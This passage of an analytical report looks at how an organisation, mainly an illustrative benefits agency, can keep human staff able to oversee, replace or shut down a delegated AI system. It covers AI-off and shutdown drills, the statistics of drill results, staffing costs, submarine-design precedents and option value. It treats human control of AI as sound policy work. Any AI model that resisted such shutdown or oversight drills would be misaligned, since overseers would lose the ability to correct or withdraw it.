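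FAA's *Proficiency checks* (2008) set the same intervals for airline captains as the newer text in LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*, which also requires the yearly check to be in the type of aircraft they fly. The closest precedent for an AI-off test is an eCFR rule for pilots who may use an autopilot in place of a second pilot. They must show, both with and without the autopilot, that they can fly competently on instruments and handle complex air traffic instructions. An equivalent rule at the agency would have each overseer judge claims with the AI's help and then without it.

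### Can a site run for 72 hours without AI?

A proposal from 2026 would have critical sites, such as chemical plants and hospitals, prove that they can run for 72 hours without AI. It suggests three measures:

- how long staff take to reach stable manual control;
- how many errors they make without AI;
- what share of them have taken part in an AI-off drill.

For a chemical plant, the first target might be to stabilize a unit within 30 minutes. Managers would agree in advance on the signs that require switching the AI off, and the operator at the console could switch it off without waiting for the AI team. Afterwards the AI would return only as an adviser, while people ran the unit and compared the AI's advice with their own decisions.

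The proposal includes an imagined exercise in which staff expect to stabilise a distillation column in 15 to 30 minutes but take considerably longer. This is a plausible guess, but not evidence about real plants.

Seventy-two hours is a sensible length for testing whether a site can survive an outage, but too short for testing whether it could reverse its delegation. In three working days, the agency's 40 overseers could decide 1,200 claims by hand if none were on leave. About 1,000 urgent claims would arrive in that time, so the agency could pass a 72-hour test on urgent claims without keeping any other caseworkers. If it then withdrew its AI for good, 92,000 claims a month would go undecided. To test whether it could reverse its delegation, the agency would have to run a longer drill on a sample of its work, or show that it can train newcomers as fast as its plan assumes.

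No organisation seems to have published the results of a full AI-off drill. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that partners at Boston Consulting Group recommend "days without AI", but not that anyone has held one. Hospitals come closer with exercises in working without their computer networks, and *Hospitals are very online*, an opinion article in Fierce Healthcare, calls for regular ones. By contrast, CBS News' *Allegheny General Hospital and AHN conduct wide-ranging, in-depth mock river rescue* reports that the hospital used a large drill in Pittsburgh, with 30 mock patients, to try out a new AI tool for keeping records.

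Outages are unplanned tests of retained competence. ITPro reported that services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions of two to three hours in early September 2026. A customer that relied on one of these companies as a backup for another may have lost access to both. An organisation could learn a lot about its dependence on AI from such an outage, but only if somebody measured what staff managed to do during it.

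Staff may also switch to another AI during a drill. During a Microsoft 365 outage, one in eleven Copilot users switched to a different AI tool, according to a CultureAI analysis in ITPro's *Looking for workarounds*. A drill that blocks only the official tool would therefore partly measure how well staff use unofficial ones.

### One drill for each competence

Suppose the agency has kept 50 practised caseworkers and wants to test their manual competence. On a random day each year, it gives each of them ten new claims, blocks every AI tool, and has them use the manual entry screens. A second person checks the 500 decisions before they go out. The agency records how long the first decision took, the average time per claim (compared with the old 48 minutes), and the share of decisions that the checker would change. Timing the first decision is useful because a delay would probably mean that someone's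 password had expired.

The oversight drill would hide known faults in the work that overseers check. The agency could copy 300 closed files and alter 20 of the copies to make the decision wrong, perhaps by treating a plumber's winter pay as her yearly income. The drill should also include some correct decisions that look odd, or an overseer who rejects everything would score full marks. Because the files are copies, no claimant could lose money.

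Overseers should also have to explain what went wrong. TV Tech's *The Broadcast Fault Drill That Keeps New Engineers Ready to Go Live* proposes a 40-minute exercise in which a trainee television engineer has to check an AI-written summary that confidently identifies the wrong fault against the evidence. At the agency, the summary might attribute the rise in refusals to a change in the law, when the real cause is a software update.

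The agency can practise shutdown on a second copy of its AI, which handles renewals for one region. Staff would first go through the steps on a test system. Later, on an unannounced weekday, a manager would order them to stop the regional copy without help from the technician who knows it best. The agency would measure how long they took to hold the debt letters and stop the system, then count any letters or payments that went out wrongly. If the region's payment file was not ready a day before the payment run, staff would abandon the drill and restart the AI.

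### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the agency holds the shutdown drill every month for a year and succeeds every time. If each attempt had a 22% chance of failing, 12 successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05. The results therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 22% at 95% confidence. For n drills without a failure, the highest rate they leave open is

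1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

At one drill a month, 299 drills would take almost 25 years, and by then the agency would have different staff and software. A single failure also changes the result considerably. If 11 of the 12 drills succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 34%.

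These are upper limits rather than best guesses. If the agency had initially considered every failure rate equally likely, its estimate after 12 successes would be 1/14, or about 7%. That rate may be good enough for a system whose failure would delay some letters, but not for one that people rely on for food.

The agency can learn more from each drill by recording details such as how long it took, as well as whether it succeeded. If the limit is four hours, twelve shutdowns that each took about an hour are more reassuring than twelve that each took three hours and fifty minutes. The agency can also practise the step most likely to fail, such as holding the debt letters, separately and far more often than once a month. One failure can be more useful than a year of successes, because it usually points to something that somebody can fix.

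The formula assumes that the drills are independent and resemble the real event. If the same five technicians carry out all 12, the agency has learned mostly about those five.

### Tests that mislead

Drills often differ from real failures in ways that make success more likely. The first is that participants may have rehearsed. Participants in the Pittsburgh hospital exercise followed detailed scripts, which is reasonable for actors playing patients but would be a problem if the staff also knew what was coming. The NRC addresses this problem by limiting repeated material and expecting plants to keep operators who have finished a test item apart from those who have not.

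Managers may also put their best people on duty for a drill. Choosing the date and the staff at random would prevent this, and so would publishing the share of staff who have never taken part. Managers have less reason to arrange a success if a failure does not count against them. *Weathering the Unexpected* makes it a condition of the whole exercise that the organisation fixes the fault rather than reprimanding whoever was there.

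The hardest problem to avoid is testing people only on quiet days, because those are the safest days for a drill. Such a drill may miss problems that appear under more difficult conditions. Waymo's cars had no notable trouble in the first hours of the San Francisco blackout, so a drill that ended then would have looked like a success. The agency could hold its first drill on a quiet day and, if that succeeds, hold another in the week before a payment run. Even then, it would probably not want to hold one during a recession.

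### Tests that do harm

Google's exercises have caused accidental outages and sometimes cost the company revenue. To limit this, Google has experts from several teams review each test beforehand, requires a plan for undoing it, and keeps a central team ready to step in.

At Chernobyl in 1986, a test led to a far worse accident than the one it was meant to guard against. If the power station lost outside electricity, its diesel generators would need about a minute to take over the cooling pumps. Engineers wanted to find out whether a slowing turbine could power the pumps during that minute.

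Staff at Chernobyl had planned the test for 25 April, but the grid controller in Kyiv needed the electricity and asked them to wait. The delay of about nine hours left the test to a less prepared night shift. The plan required the reactor to produce at least 700 megawatts of heat. Its power accidentally fell almost to zero, and the operators could raise it to only about 200 megawatts, a level at which this type of reactor was unstable. They ran the test anyway, and when they pressed the emergency shutdown button at the end, the control rods briefly increased the power as they entered the core, and the reactor exploded.

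The reactor's design was a deeper cause than the test, since a shutdown button should never add power. But the operators could have avoided the accident simply by cancelling the test when the power was far below the planned level. The agency needs a similar rule for its drills. If the payment file is already late on the morning of a shutdown drill, or the people who prepared for the drill have gone home, the duty manager should be able to cancel it without asking anyone.

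## What does it cost to keep people able to take over?

A drill takes the agency a day's work, but employing people who can pass it is much more expensive. Each staff member costs $80,000 a year, and the total depends mostly on which competence the agency wants to keep.

| What the agency keeps | Who provides it | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown competence | A rota of six people, at a tenth of their time | $48,000 |
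| Oversight competence | 40 overseers | $3.2 million |
| Manual competence, for a tenth of claims | A cadre of 50 | $4 million |
| Manual competence, for all claims | Full standby of 500 | $40 million |

The agency needs the 40 overseers anyway while the AI runs, so their pay is not an extra cost of being able to reverse the delegation. If the AI costs $1 per claim (an invented fee), the AI and its overseers together cost $4.4 million a year, against $40 million for the old caseworkers. Adding the rota and the cadre would raise the $4.4 million to about $8.3 million. Full standby would cost as much as never having delegated, plus the AI's fee.

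The shutdown rota is cheap because each member spends only 16 hours a month on it, enough for a monthly drill and for keeping the list of connected programs up to date. Somebody also has to be reachable at night, which hospitals pay for separately. Under England's 2003 NHS consultant contract, a senior doctor who shares an on-call rota with four to seven others gets an extra 5% of basic salary if they may have to come in at once, and 2% if phone advice is usually enough. At 5%, the agency's rota would cost another $24,000.

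### What the wage bill leaves out

The $4 million covers only the cadre's wages. The agency must also keep the manual entry screens working, patch their security and store claim records in a form people can read. That might cost $200,000 a year (also an invented figure). The amount would be about the same for five caseworkers as for 500, so a very small cadre is expensive per head.

Training takes caseworkers away from claims, but this costs little while the AI is running. If each of the 50 caseworkers spends a week a year learning changes in the law, they decide 2,500 fewer claims, which the AI will decide for $2,500. Time spent on training is a more serious loss when it comes from overseers, because nobody else checks the files they would have checked.

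Other industries spend far more time on training. American nuclear plants commonly run five or six crews of reactor operators and keep one in training, which takes a sixth to a fifth of the operators' time. The simulator is an additional cost. A benefits cadre could manage with much less training because it practises on real claims every day, while a reactor crew can hardly practise on real emergencies.

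Caseworkers also make mistakes that the AI might not have made. Suppose the AI decides 1% of claims wrongly and the caseworkers 3%. The cadre handles 120,000 claims a year, so it would make 2,400 more wrong decisions than the AI. Having a second person check the cadre's refusals, at 12 minutes each, would take two and a half staff and cost $200,000. With the records and software, and minus the $120,000 the agency saves in AI fees on these claims, the cadre costs about $4.3 million.

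The agency could reduce these errors by giving the cadre claims on which people do better than the AI, such as those from the self-employed. But the self-employed file 8,000 claims a month and the cadre decides only 10,000, so it would get little practice at other kinds of claim.

### Six ways of keeping people ready

| Method | Example at the agency | Wages or fees a year | Competence it preserves |
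|---|---|---|---|
| Idle standby | 50 caseworkers wait to be needed | $4 million | Manual at first, then less and less |
| Cadre on live cases | 50 caseworkers decide a tenth of claims | $3.9 million, after the AI's fee | Manual, including the ability to teach it; some oversight |
| Rotation | Each of the 40 overseers decides ten claims a month unaided | $160,000 | Oversight; manual, in too few people |
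| Reserves | 290 former caseworkers with other jobs come back to practise | $4 million | Manual, in many more people |
| Retainers | 150 retired caseworkers get $2,400 and a paid week of training | $610,000 | Manual, for some years |
| Simulation alone | The 40 overseers spend a week on old files and staged faults | $67,000, plus the exercises | Shutdown; much of oversight; manual only in people who already had it |

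Keeping caseworkers idle on standby is hard to justify in an office, because they cost the same whether they wait or decide live claims. Deciding claims saves the agency the AI's fee, but this saving is only $120,000 for a whole cadre, since a claim costs about $33 when a caseworker decides it and $1 when the AI does. The main benefit is that practice keeps the cadre able to do the work. Overseers can also compare the AI's decisions with the cadre's independent ones.

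The agency could get many more people for the same money by keeping them in reserve. American law has long required most military reservists to attend at least 48 drills and 14 days of training a year. A drill lasts about four hours and earns a full day's basic pay, so a reservist attends for roughly 38 days and gets 62 days' pay. That is 17% of a full-time year's basic pay, leaving out bonuses, health insurance and equipment. At the same rate, a reserve caseworker would cost the agency $13,800 a year, and $4 million would pay for 290 of them. They would normally decide about 9,200 claims a month, nearly as many as the full-time cadre, but in an emergency the agency could call up all 290, who could decide 58,000 a month.

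Each reservist would decide only about 380 claims a year, and nobody has measured whether that is enough to keep a caseworker competent. American reactor operators have a lower minimum, 224 to 240 hours of shifts a year compared with the reservist's roughly 300, but they also train in addition to those shifts.

Reserves are also expensive to renew. Training one newcomer costs about $36,000, counting four months of the trainee's pay and a third of a trainer's. If a tenth of people leave each year, a cadre of 50 must train five newcomers annually, at a cost of about $180,000, while a reserve of 290 must train 29, at about $1 million. The reservists' other employers must also be willing to release them at short notice. Other public offices seem the most natural place to find reservists, provided those offices won't face their own emergency at the same time.

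A mix of full-time caseworkers and reservists would probably suit the agency better than either alone. Half the money would pay for 25 full-time caseworkers, who could keep up with the rules and teach, and the other half for 145 reservists.

Keeping a list of retired caseworkers costs even less, but the list gets shorter every year and the law keeps changing. Rotation and simulation cost least because they use people the agency already employs, but for the same reason they don't increase the number of people who could decide claims after the AI is withdrawn. Both are good ways to maintain oversight competence, and simulation is almost the only way to practise a shutdown without actually shutting the system down.

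### Submarine designers

Some of the most detailed estimates of what it costs to retain skilled people when there isn't enough work for them are about American submarine designers. In the mid-2000s, the US Navy faced several years without a new class of nuclear submarine to design, for the first time since it began building them. The two shipyards with the necessary designers and engineers, Electric Boat and Newport News, could each let them go and rebuild the workforce later, or pay to keep more of them than it had work for.

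*Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), a study for the Navy by the American research institute RAND, compared these choices. It assumed that the next design would start in 2014 and take 15 years and 35 million hours of work. Its model tracks a shipyard's designers as they gain experience, retire, resign or lose their jobs. When the new design starts, the yard can hire only gradually, and new designers are slow at first. A yard that starts with too few experienced people therefore finishes late, and the model adds 1% to the cost for each 1% of delay.

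| Constant 2006 dollars | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Delay if the yard keeps no extra designers | About 3 years | About 7 years |
| Cheapest number of designers and engineers to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of the extra people until the design starts | $600 million | $900 million |
| That cost plus the new design | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Cost of the new design if the yard rebuilds instead | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
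| Saving from keeping people | 10% | 36% |

*Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007) explains that the 800 and 1,050 include people the yards would need for other work anyway. Electric Boat already had work for at least 400. Keeping more than about 1,400 people would have cost Electric Boat more than letting them go and rebuilding.

The extra designers cost about $200,000 each per year, which is much more than a salary because it includes benefits, buildings, management, training and the yard's profit. An organisation that budgets for standby capacity from payroll alone may cover only half the real cost.

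The savings from keeping people depend heavily on how much delay adds to the cost of rebuilding. At Electric Boat, a three-year delay on a 15-year schedule adds a fifth. Without that added cost, rebuilding there would have cost roughly $3.25 billion, less than the $3.5 billion for keeping people. At Newport News, it would have cost about $4 billion, so keeping people would still have been slightly cheaper. RAND based the added cost on four earlier submarine programmes, in which costs rose with delays, but not at a constant rate. The workforce figures came from the two yards, which would have received the money, although RAND compared them with figures from other shipyards. The forecast was never properly tested, because the Navy formally began developing its next class, the Columbia, in 2011.

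RAND also estimated the cost of oversight. The Navy's own engineers check that a design meets safety and performance standards, and they design some components themselves. Keeping enough of them at the Navy's Carderock research centre would have cost $30 million to $35 million a year, compared with about $100 million at Electric Boat or $150 million at Newport News for each additional year without a new design. For submarines, as for benefits, keeping people who judge the work costs less than keeping people who do it, though the gap is much narrower here than between the agency's overseers and full standby.

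Surplus designers also need something to do. The yards could have improved the existing Virginia class or designed submarines that nobody would build, but RAND doubted that either would preserve skills as well as a real project. Both yards believed that designers who spent more than a year supporting existing submarines began to lose their skill at designing new ones. If overseeing casework has a similar effect, the agency can't assume that its overseers can still do the casework themselves.

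RAND preferred to start the next design in 2009 and spread the same work over 20 years. No yard would then need surplus staff, and the total cost would fall by another 17% at Electric Boat and 22% at Newport News. The disadvantages were five more years of management costs and a greater risk that the design would be out of date at launch. The agency's cadre works similarly, since a small, steady supply of real work keeps people in practice without paying them to sit idle.

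The Navy, however, knew that it would need another submarine, so the money it spent on designers would reduce a later bill. The agency may never withdraw its AI, in which case it recovers only the AI's fee.

### Britain's Astute class

Britain let its submarine designers go during the long gap between its previous class of nuclear submarines and the Astute class, whose first boat entered service in 2010. According to RAND, the cost of designing the Astute grew by 112% and the design time by 84%. Construction also became more expensive because the builders started work before enough of the design was ready.

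*Learning from Experience* (Schank, Lacroix and colleagues, 2011), a RAND study for the British Ministry of Defence, concluded that the ministry and its contractors had greatly underestimated the effect of the gap, and had also underestimated the effect of the ministry's decision to transfer responsibilities to the private sector. That transfer reduced the ministry's part in overseeing the work just when its contractors were out of practice.

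The Astute shows that a gap can be expensive, but its 112% overrun can't all be attributed to the gap. Complicated designs can go badly wrong without any loss of skill. The American Seawolf class was designed when one submarine project overlapped with the next, and its costs still grew by 212% and its schedule by 107%.

Britain recovered partly by borrowing designers from Electric Boat, who helped to finish the Astute from 2003. They could do so because the United States had kept them employed. *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005) advised the ministry to keep a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen whenever demand was low, and to work with other countries. A benefits agency could borrow caseworkers in the same way only if a neighbouring agency still had some.

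### Giving people tasks that the AI could do

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes that AI systems that assign work should occasionally give people tasks that would otherwise go to an AI, so that people maintain their skills. The paper describes the drawback as "minor inefficiencies".

How minor these costs are depends on how much more a person costs than the AI. If the agency gives people one claim in a hundred, it needs five caseworkers, at a net cost of $388,000 a year. That adds about 9% to the $4.4 million it spends on the AI and its overseers. If it gives them one claim in ten, the running cost nearly doubles. Both options are far cheaper than deciding every claim by hand, but a manager who looks only at this year's budget would see a large increase in spending and no more claims decided.

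The paper also proposes that such systems help junior staff learn. It argues that watching an AI work is too passive, so the system should track what each junior can do and choose tasks just beyond that. The system could provide a template or a partial answer at first, then gradually less help. A new caseworker might begin with ordinary payslips, move on to irregular income, and eventually decide disability claims where the medical letters conflict. The paper suggests having experts write out their reasons for a judgement, or predict how a plan might fail, so that they can't simply approve it.

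The paper does not test these proposals. A busy office will be tempted to suspend the practice tasks whenever a backlog builds up. The system would also choose which claimants get a learner, who will be slower than the AI and perhaps less accurate. An experienced colleague could check the learner's decisions before they go out, but the agency must then count that colleague's time as well.

### Training juniors when the routine work has gone

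Accounting firms are already paying for training that used to come with the job. Junior auditors learned by checking payrolls and contracts, and clients paid for those hours. If AI does the checking, the firm has to pay for the training separately.

KPMG expects that within two or three years people will no longer do routine tests in areas such as payroll and revenue contracts, according to *ביקרנו במחנה שבו KPMG מלמדת רואי חשבון לחשוב בצורה ביקורתית* (2026), an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. In the summer of 2026, the firm brought almost 1,000 American interns from its audit and assurance divisions to its training centre in Florida for a few days of exercises in judgement. In one exercise, teams had to design a logo while the organisers took away team members and banned scissors. In another, which lasted two hours and was closer to auditing, teams studied a bakery's profit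 and loss statements, press articles and a staff chart to decide whether an employee had embezzled money.

KPMG's training centre cost $450 million to build. If it lasts 30 years and all of the firm's roughly 35,000 American employees use it, that is about $430 per employee a year, before running costs. Paying staff while they train could easily cost more. Junior staff start on about $80,000 a year, so each month one of them spends training instead of working for clients costs the firm about $6,700. For 855 new auditors (90% of the summer's 950 audit interns), that would be $5.7 million a month.

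EY's American firm is trying a longer programme, starting in its audit department. According to *Místo osmi týdnů celoroční zácvik* (2026), an article on the Czech business site e15, EY has added 8 to 12 months of paid training to its usual eight-week internship. Students typically do the training during their last year at university, and EY wants those who succeed to start in a more senior job than graduates used to.

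Rob Hillard, Deloitte's chief executive for Asia-Pacific, said the firm was hiring record numbers of graduates and "investing more than ever" in training them, but he gave no amount (Entrepreneur, *This Common 'Negative Perception' Is Holding Back New Graduates*, 2026). The same article cites a Business Insider report that PwC plans to cut entry-level hiring in the United States by about a third over three years, partly because of AI. That saves money now, but if the usual share of recruits stay, PwC will have about a third fewer experienced auditors from those years' intakes.

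Thomson Reuters Institute's *How accountants learn judgment in the age of AI* argues that firms should replace learning "by osmosis" with deliberate training based on simulations. This seems sensible if the routine work has gone. However, a KPMG manager told Globes that the profession used to rely on about five years of projects to prepare someone to be a manager, and a few days of exercises can hardly replace all of that. None of the firms appears to have published evidence on how well the new training works.

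The new programmes also mainly teach oversight. KPMG designed its exercises around what it expects juniors to do, including checking the output of AI agents. Someone trained this way may become good at noticing that a set of accounts makes no sense without ever having tested a payroll by hand. If a firm also wanted to be able to audit without AI, it would have to give some juniors real payrolls to test, and either charge clients for the extra hours or pay for them itself.

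## When is that cost worth paying, and who should bear it?

The benefits agency has a reason to pay $4 million a year for a cadre of 50 caseworkers because it may want to go back to using caseworkers and could not easily get them back. If its AI were certain to run well forever, that money would be wasted. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value keeping such a choice open, using land as their example.

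### Option value

Suppose a government can build on a valley now, or leave it alone and decide again in ten years. It cannot undo the building. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that average forecasts undervalue leaving the valley alone. In ten years the government will know more and can choose whichever use has turned out better. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the difference as

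option value = average of the better outcome − better of the two average outcomes

This value is never negative, and it does not depend on anyone disliking risk. But it is zero if the government learns nothing by waiting. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the three conditions for it.

Suppose the agency's cadre of caseworkers would save $400 million if the AI had to be withdrawn. In its first year with the AI, the agency thinks there is a 90% chance that the system is sound, with a 0.1% chance of withdrawal each year, and a 10% chance that it is fragile, with a 5% chance each year. The average chance of withdrawal is 0.59% a year, so the cadre would save about $2.4 million a year on average, which is less than it costs. A manager who goes by this average would dismiss the caseworkers.

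But suppose a year of operation will show whether the AI is fragile. Keeping the cadre for that year costs a net $1.6 million. If the AI proves fragile, the cadre is then worth $16 million a year more than it costs. A 10% chance of that is worth $1.6 million a year, which recovers the cost of the trial year after about one more year.

This assumes that the agency could not rebuild its caseworker staff. If neighbouring agencies still had people who could teach, training 50 newcomers would cost about $1.8 million and take four months. The agency would need to do this only if the AI proved fragile. Dismissing the caseworkers now would therefore cost it less than $1 million on average, even counting the risk during those four months, which would make dismissal the better choice.

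Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later used "option value" for the value of being able to postpone an investment. Fisher considered this equivalent to the older concept, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them. The older concept measures what learning is worth if the valley survives, while the newer one measures the net value of preserving it. In the agency's case, only the newer one subtracts the trial year's $1.6 million cost.

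### Laying up a ship

Dixit and Pindyck also modelled a firm that can build a plant, run it, mothball it, restart it or scrap it. Martin and Brandão applied the model to drillships in *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*. Almost half of all drillships were idle in December 2018, four years after oil prices crashed.

| In the model | Drillship | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
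| Running cost | $45.6 million a year | $40 million a year for 500 caseworkers |
| Upkeep while idle | $5.5 million a year | $4 million a year for a cadre of 50 |
| Restart | $60 million | Eight months of recovery |
| Starting from nothing | $346.5 million for a new ship | 16 months of recovery, with five retirees as the first teachers |
| Scrap value | $30.7 million | None |

Running the ship costs $125,000 a day. Because laying it up and restarting it are expensive and rates may recover, the owner should operate at a loss until the daily rate falls to about $69,000, then lay the ship up and restart it only when the rate reaches about $203,000. Building a new ship makes sense only at about $384,000. So at a rate of $300,000, an owner would restart an idle ship but would not replace a scrapped one.

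Similarly, an agency without a cadre might keep using a bad AI that an agency with a cadre would drop. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which institutions pass a "reversibility threshold" beyond which rebuilding human expertise costs so much that they have no rational reason to try. The paper does not specify where that threshold lies.

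Upkeep isn't always worthwhile. In Martin and Brandão's model, owners should scrap an idle ship if upkeep exceeds about $7 million a year or a restart costs more than about $85 million. Keeping it idle also makes sense only if daily rates are volatile enough, because an owner who expects little change has little reason to wait.

The comparison fits people poorly in one important way, because the model's restart cost stays at $60 million however long the ship is idle. Caseworkers forget, leave and retire, so recovery takes longer each year unless the agency pays for practice and new recruits. Ship owners recognise part of this problem when they use "warm stacking", which keeps some of the crew. The model includes only "cold stacking", which lays off everyone.

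Daily rates also tend to give some warning, whereas an AI can disappear suddenly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. One of them did not return to users worldwide until 1 July. That model had been public for only three days when it was withdrawn, so few organisations can have depended on it, but any that did would have had no time to train anyone.

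### How likely must a withdrawal be?

Suppose each month without full service costs claimants and the public $50 million, or $500 for each claim that arrives. The yearly chance of withdrawal at which a cadre pays for itself is

break-even chance = yearly cost / saving if the AI is withdrawn

Keeping a cadre of 50 caseworkers costs $4 million a year. It would cut recovery from 16 months to eight, saving $400 million, so it pays for itself if the chance of needing it in a given year exceeds 1%. Full standby would eliminate the remaining eight months but costs another $36 million a year, which is justified only if that chance exceeds 9%. A middle option is to keep 125 caseworkers, who could train another 375 in one four-month round.

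| Caseworkers kept | Extra cost a year | Recovery time | Extra saving | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rather than none | $4 million | 8 months rather than 16 | $400 million | 1% |
| 125 rather than 50 | $6 million | 4 months rather than 8 | $200 million | 3% |
| 500 rather than 125 | $30 million | None rather than 4 months | $200 million | 15% |

The agency should judge each increase in standby staff separately. If the chance of needing them is 6% a year, the last 375 caseworkers cost $30 million a year and save only $12 million a year on average. Comparing full standby directly with keeping nobody would hide this, because spending $40 million a year to save $800 million when the staff are needed is worthwhile at any yearly chance above 5%.

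The results also depend heavily on the assumption that a month without service costs $50 million. If it cost only $5 million, the chance of needing the cadre would have to be 10% to justify the expense. But the calculation leaves out the backlog after recovery, which is about half as large with a cadre.

### When nobody knows the chance

The agency can't learn from its own experience whether the yearly chance of a withdrawal is above 1%, because ten years without one would still be consistent with a yearly chance of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

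The general record of past withdrawals may also understate how often withdrawal was justified. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of them nobody stopped the system. In some cases a stop was possible, but nobody had the legal authority or technical capacity to carry it out.

If three equally credible advisers give the agency estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the average is 3.7%, which justifies keeping 125 caseworkers but not 500. Without the most pessimistic adviser, the average is 0.55%, which doesn't justify even the cadre of 50. The agency should therefore examine the reasons for the 10% estimate first. It could instead choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, since wasting $4 million is better than losing $400 million, but that rule would justify almost any precaution against a large loss.

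A cadre is probably worth more if many organisations withdraw the same AI at once, because they would compete for the same teachers and recruits, as states did for COBOL programmers in 2020. Suppose this lengthened recovery from 16 months to 28 without a cadre, and from eight months to 12 with one. The cadre would then save 16 months, or $800 million, and its break-even chance would fall to 0.5%.

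### Why firms keep too little

Suppose a private insurer faces the same figures, but bears only $10 million of the monthly $50 million, while customers waiting for their money bear the rest. A cadre saves the insurer $80 million rather than $400 million, so the insurer will pay for one only if the yearly chance of withdrawal exceeds 5%. If the chance is between 1% and 5%, the public would gain from a cadre that the insurer has no financial reason to keep.

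The insurer may also expect to hire experienced staff from its rivals in an emergency. If that would let it recover in ten months without a cadre, keeping one saves only two months, or $20 million, and the break-even chance rises to 20%. But if every insurer goes without a cadre for this reason, none will have experienced staff for the others to hire, and each will need 16 months to recover.

Economists have known about a version of this problem since Gary Becker's work in the 1960s. A firm that trains someone in a skill other firms can use may lose that person before it recovers the cost. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) points out that firms used to train people anyway because they needed them to do the work, and people learned by doing it. Firms that can use AI for that work no longer have this reason to train people.

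*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models two identical firms that choose how far to involve workers in tasks the AI does better. Involvement lowers output now but builds skill, which workers can take to the other firm. In one example, one firm ends up involving its workers fully and the other not at all, and the second earns about 4% more per worker because it benefits from skill built at the first firm's expense. The example assumes an AI that fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later, so it shows only that this outcome is possible.

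In the model, worker mobility can also increase investment in skill if workers care enough about jobs that build it, because firms that cannot compete on pay can attract staff with such jobs. But the firms then concentrate on workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, so an insurer might keep a few excellent teachers and still train no beginners.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) disputes that others bear most of the cost of lost capability. In its model, the firm that automates bears it, so the problem is a conflict of interest within the firm. If that is right, shareholders could correct it by judging managers on whether the firm can operate without AI, as well as on this year's profit. This might address the insurer's own $10 million a month, but not its customers' $40 million.

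Temporarily low AI prices could also do lasting damage. In the simulations of *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), people copy more successful peers and lose skill when they rely on AI. A temporary increase in the benefit of AI, such as a period of low prices, can leave them dependent on it even after the benefit returns to its old level. A manager who dismisses the cadre during an introductory offer may therefore be unable to reverse that decision when the offer ends.

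### Who should hold the competence, and who should pay?

| Remedy | Who pays first | Who uses or favours it | What it does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions | The firm, then its customers | Nuclear regulators | Firms may meet the wording and keep little real ability |
| Public payment for readiness | Taxpayers, or customers through a levy | Defence ministries, for shipyards | It also pays firms that would have kept the skill anyway |
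| Rules of professional bodies | Members and their employers | Some medical educators | It tests individuals, and many occupations have no such body |
| A state reserve | Taxpayers | Armed forces | It is too small if everyone needs it at once |

Licence conditions are the most direct remedy for the insurer, because all its rivals would have to bear the same cost. They also put the cost on the firms that save money by delegating. The danger is that firms will write fallback plans without keeping the staff to carry them out. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control", and that people count as a fallback only if the firm employs enough of them, keeps them competent and has them practise often. A regulator would therefore have to watch drills as well as read plans.

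Public payment works better where the public wants more readiness than it can fairly demand from one firm. If the yearly chance of withdrawal is 2%, a cadre saves the insurer an average of $1.6 million a year and everyone else $6.4 million. A public payment of $2.4 million a year would cover the insurer's shortfall and leave the public with a net gain of $4 million. The payment should depend on passing an unannounced drill, since otherwise the insurer could collect it by listing 50 people, whether or not they could do the work.

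Professional bodies are better placed to protect the training of beginners. Singh and colleagues cite proposals from medicine that would require trainees to work in settings without AI, complete a minimum number of cases unaided before they may use it, and commit to a judgement before consulting it. A medical college can enforce such rules through its examinations, but it is less able to ensure that a hospital employs enough doctors to work without AI. A professional body may also be tempted to demand more practice than patients need, because this protects its members' jobs.

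A state reserve is cheap if emergencies are independent. Ten agencies could share one cadre for $400,000 a year each. If each has a 2% yearly chance of withdrawal, then when one agency needs the cadre, there is an 83% chance that none of the other nine will need it that year. But if all ten use the same model, they may all need the cadre on the same day. Each would get five caseworkers, the same number as the retirees in the 16-month plan.

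A sensible way to divide the cost would be to require every provider of an essential service to keep a small cadre, and to have the state pay for additional teachers who could go where they were most needed. Taxpayers pay for a public agency's cadre either way, so the decision there is mostly about whose budget it comes from. If it comes from the budget that the AI was supposed to reduce, managers will be tempted to cut it first.

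### Objections

One objection is that the agency should spend the money on preventing failures instead. If the yearly chance of withdrawal is 2% and a withdrawal without a cadre costs $800 million, the average loss is $16 million a year. Better testing that halved the chance would save $8 million a year, as much as a cadre that halves the recovery time, and would also spare claimants the fault. With the chance down to 1%, the cadre would save only $4 million a year, barely covering its cost.

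This is a good reason to compare the two before funding either. But testing prevents only withdrawals caused by faults someone can find. No customer's tests could have prevented the Pentagon's ban on Claude or the order of June 2026. The more likely a withdrawal is to come from a legal or commercial dispute, the less testing can replace people.

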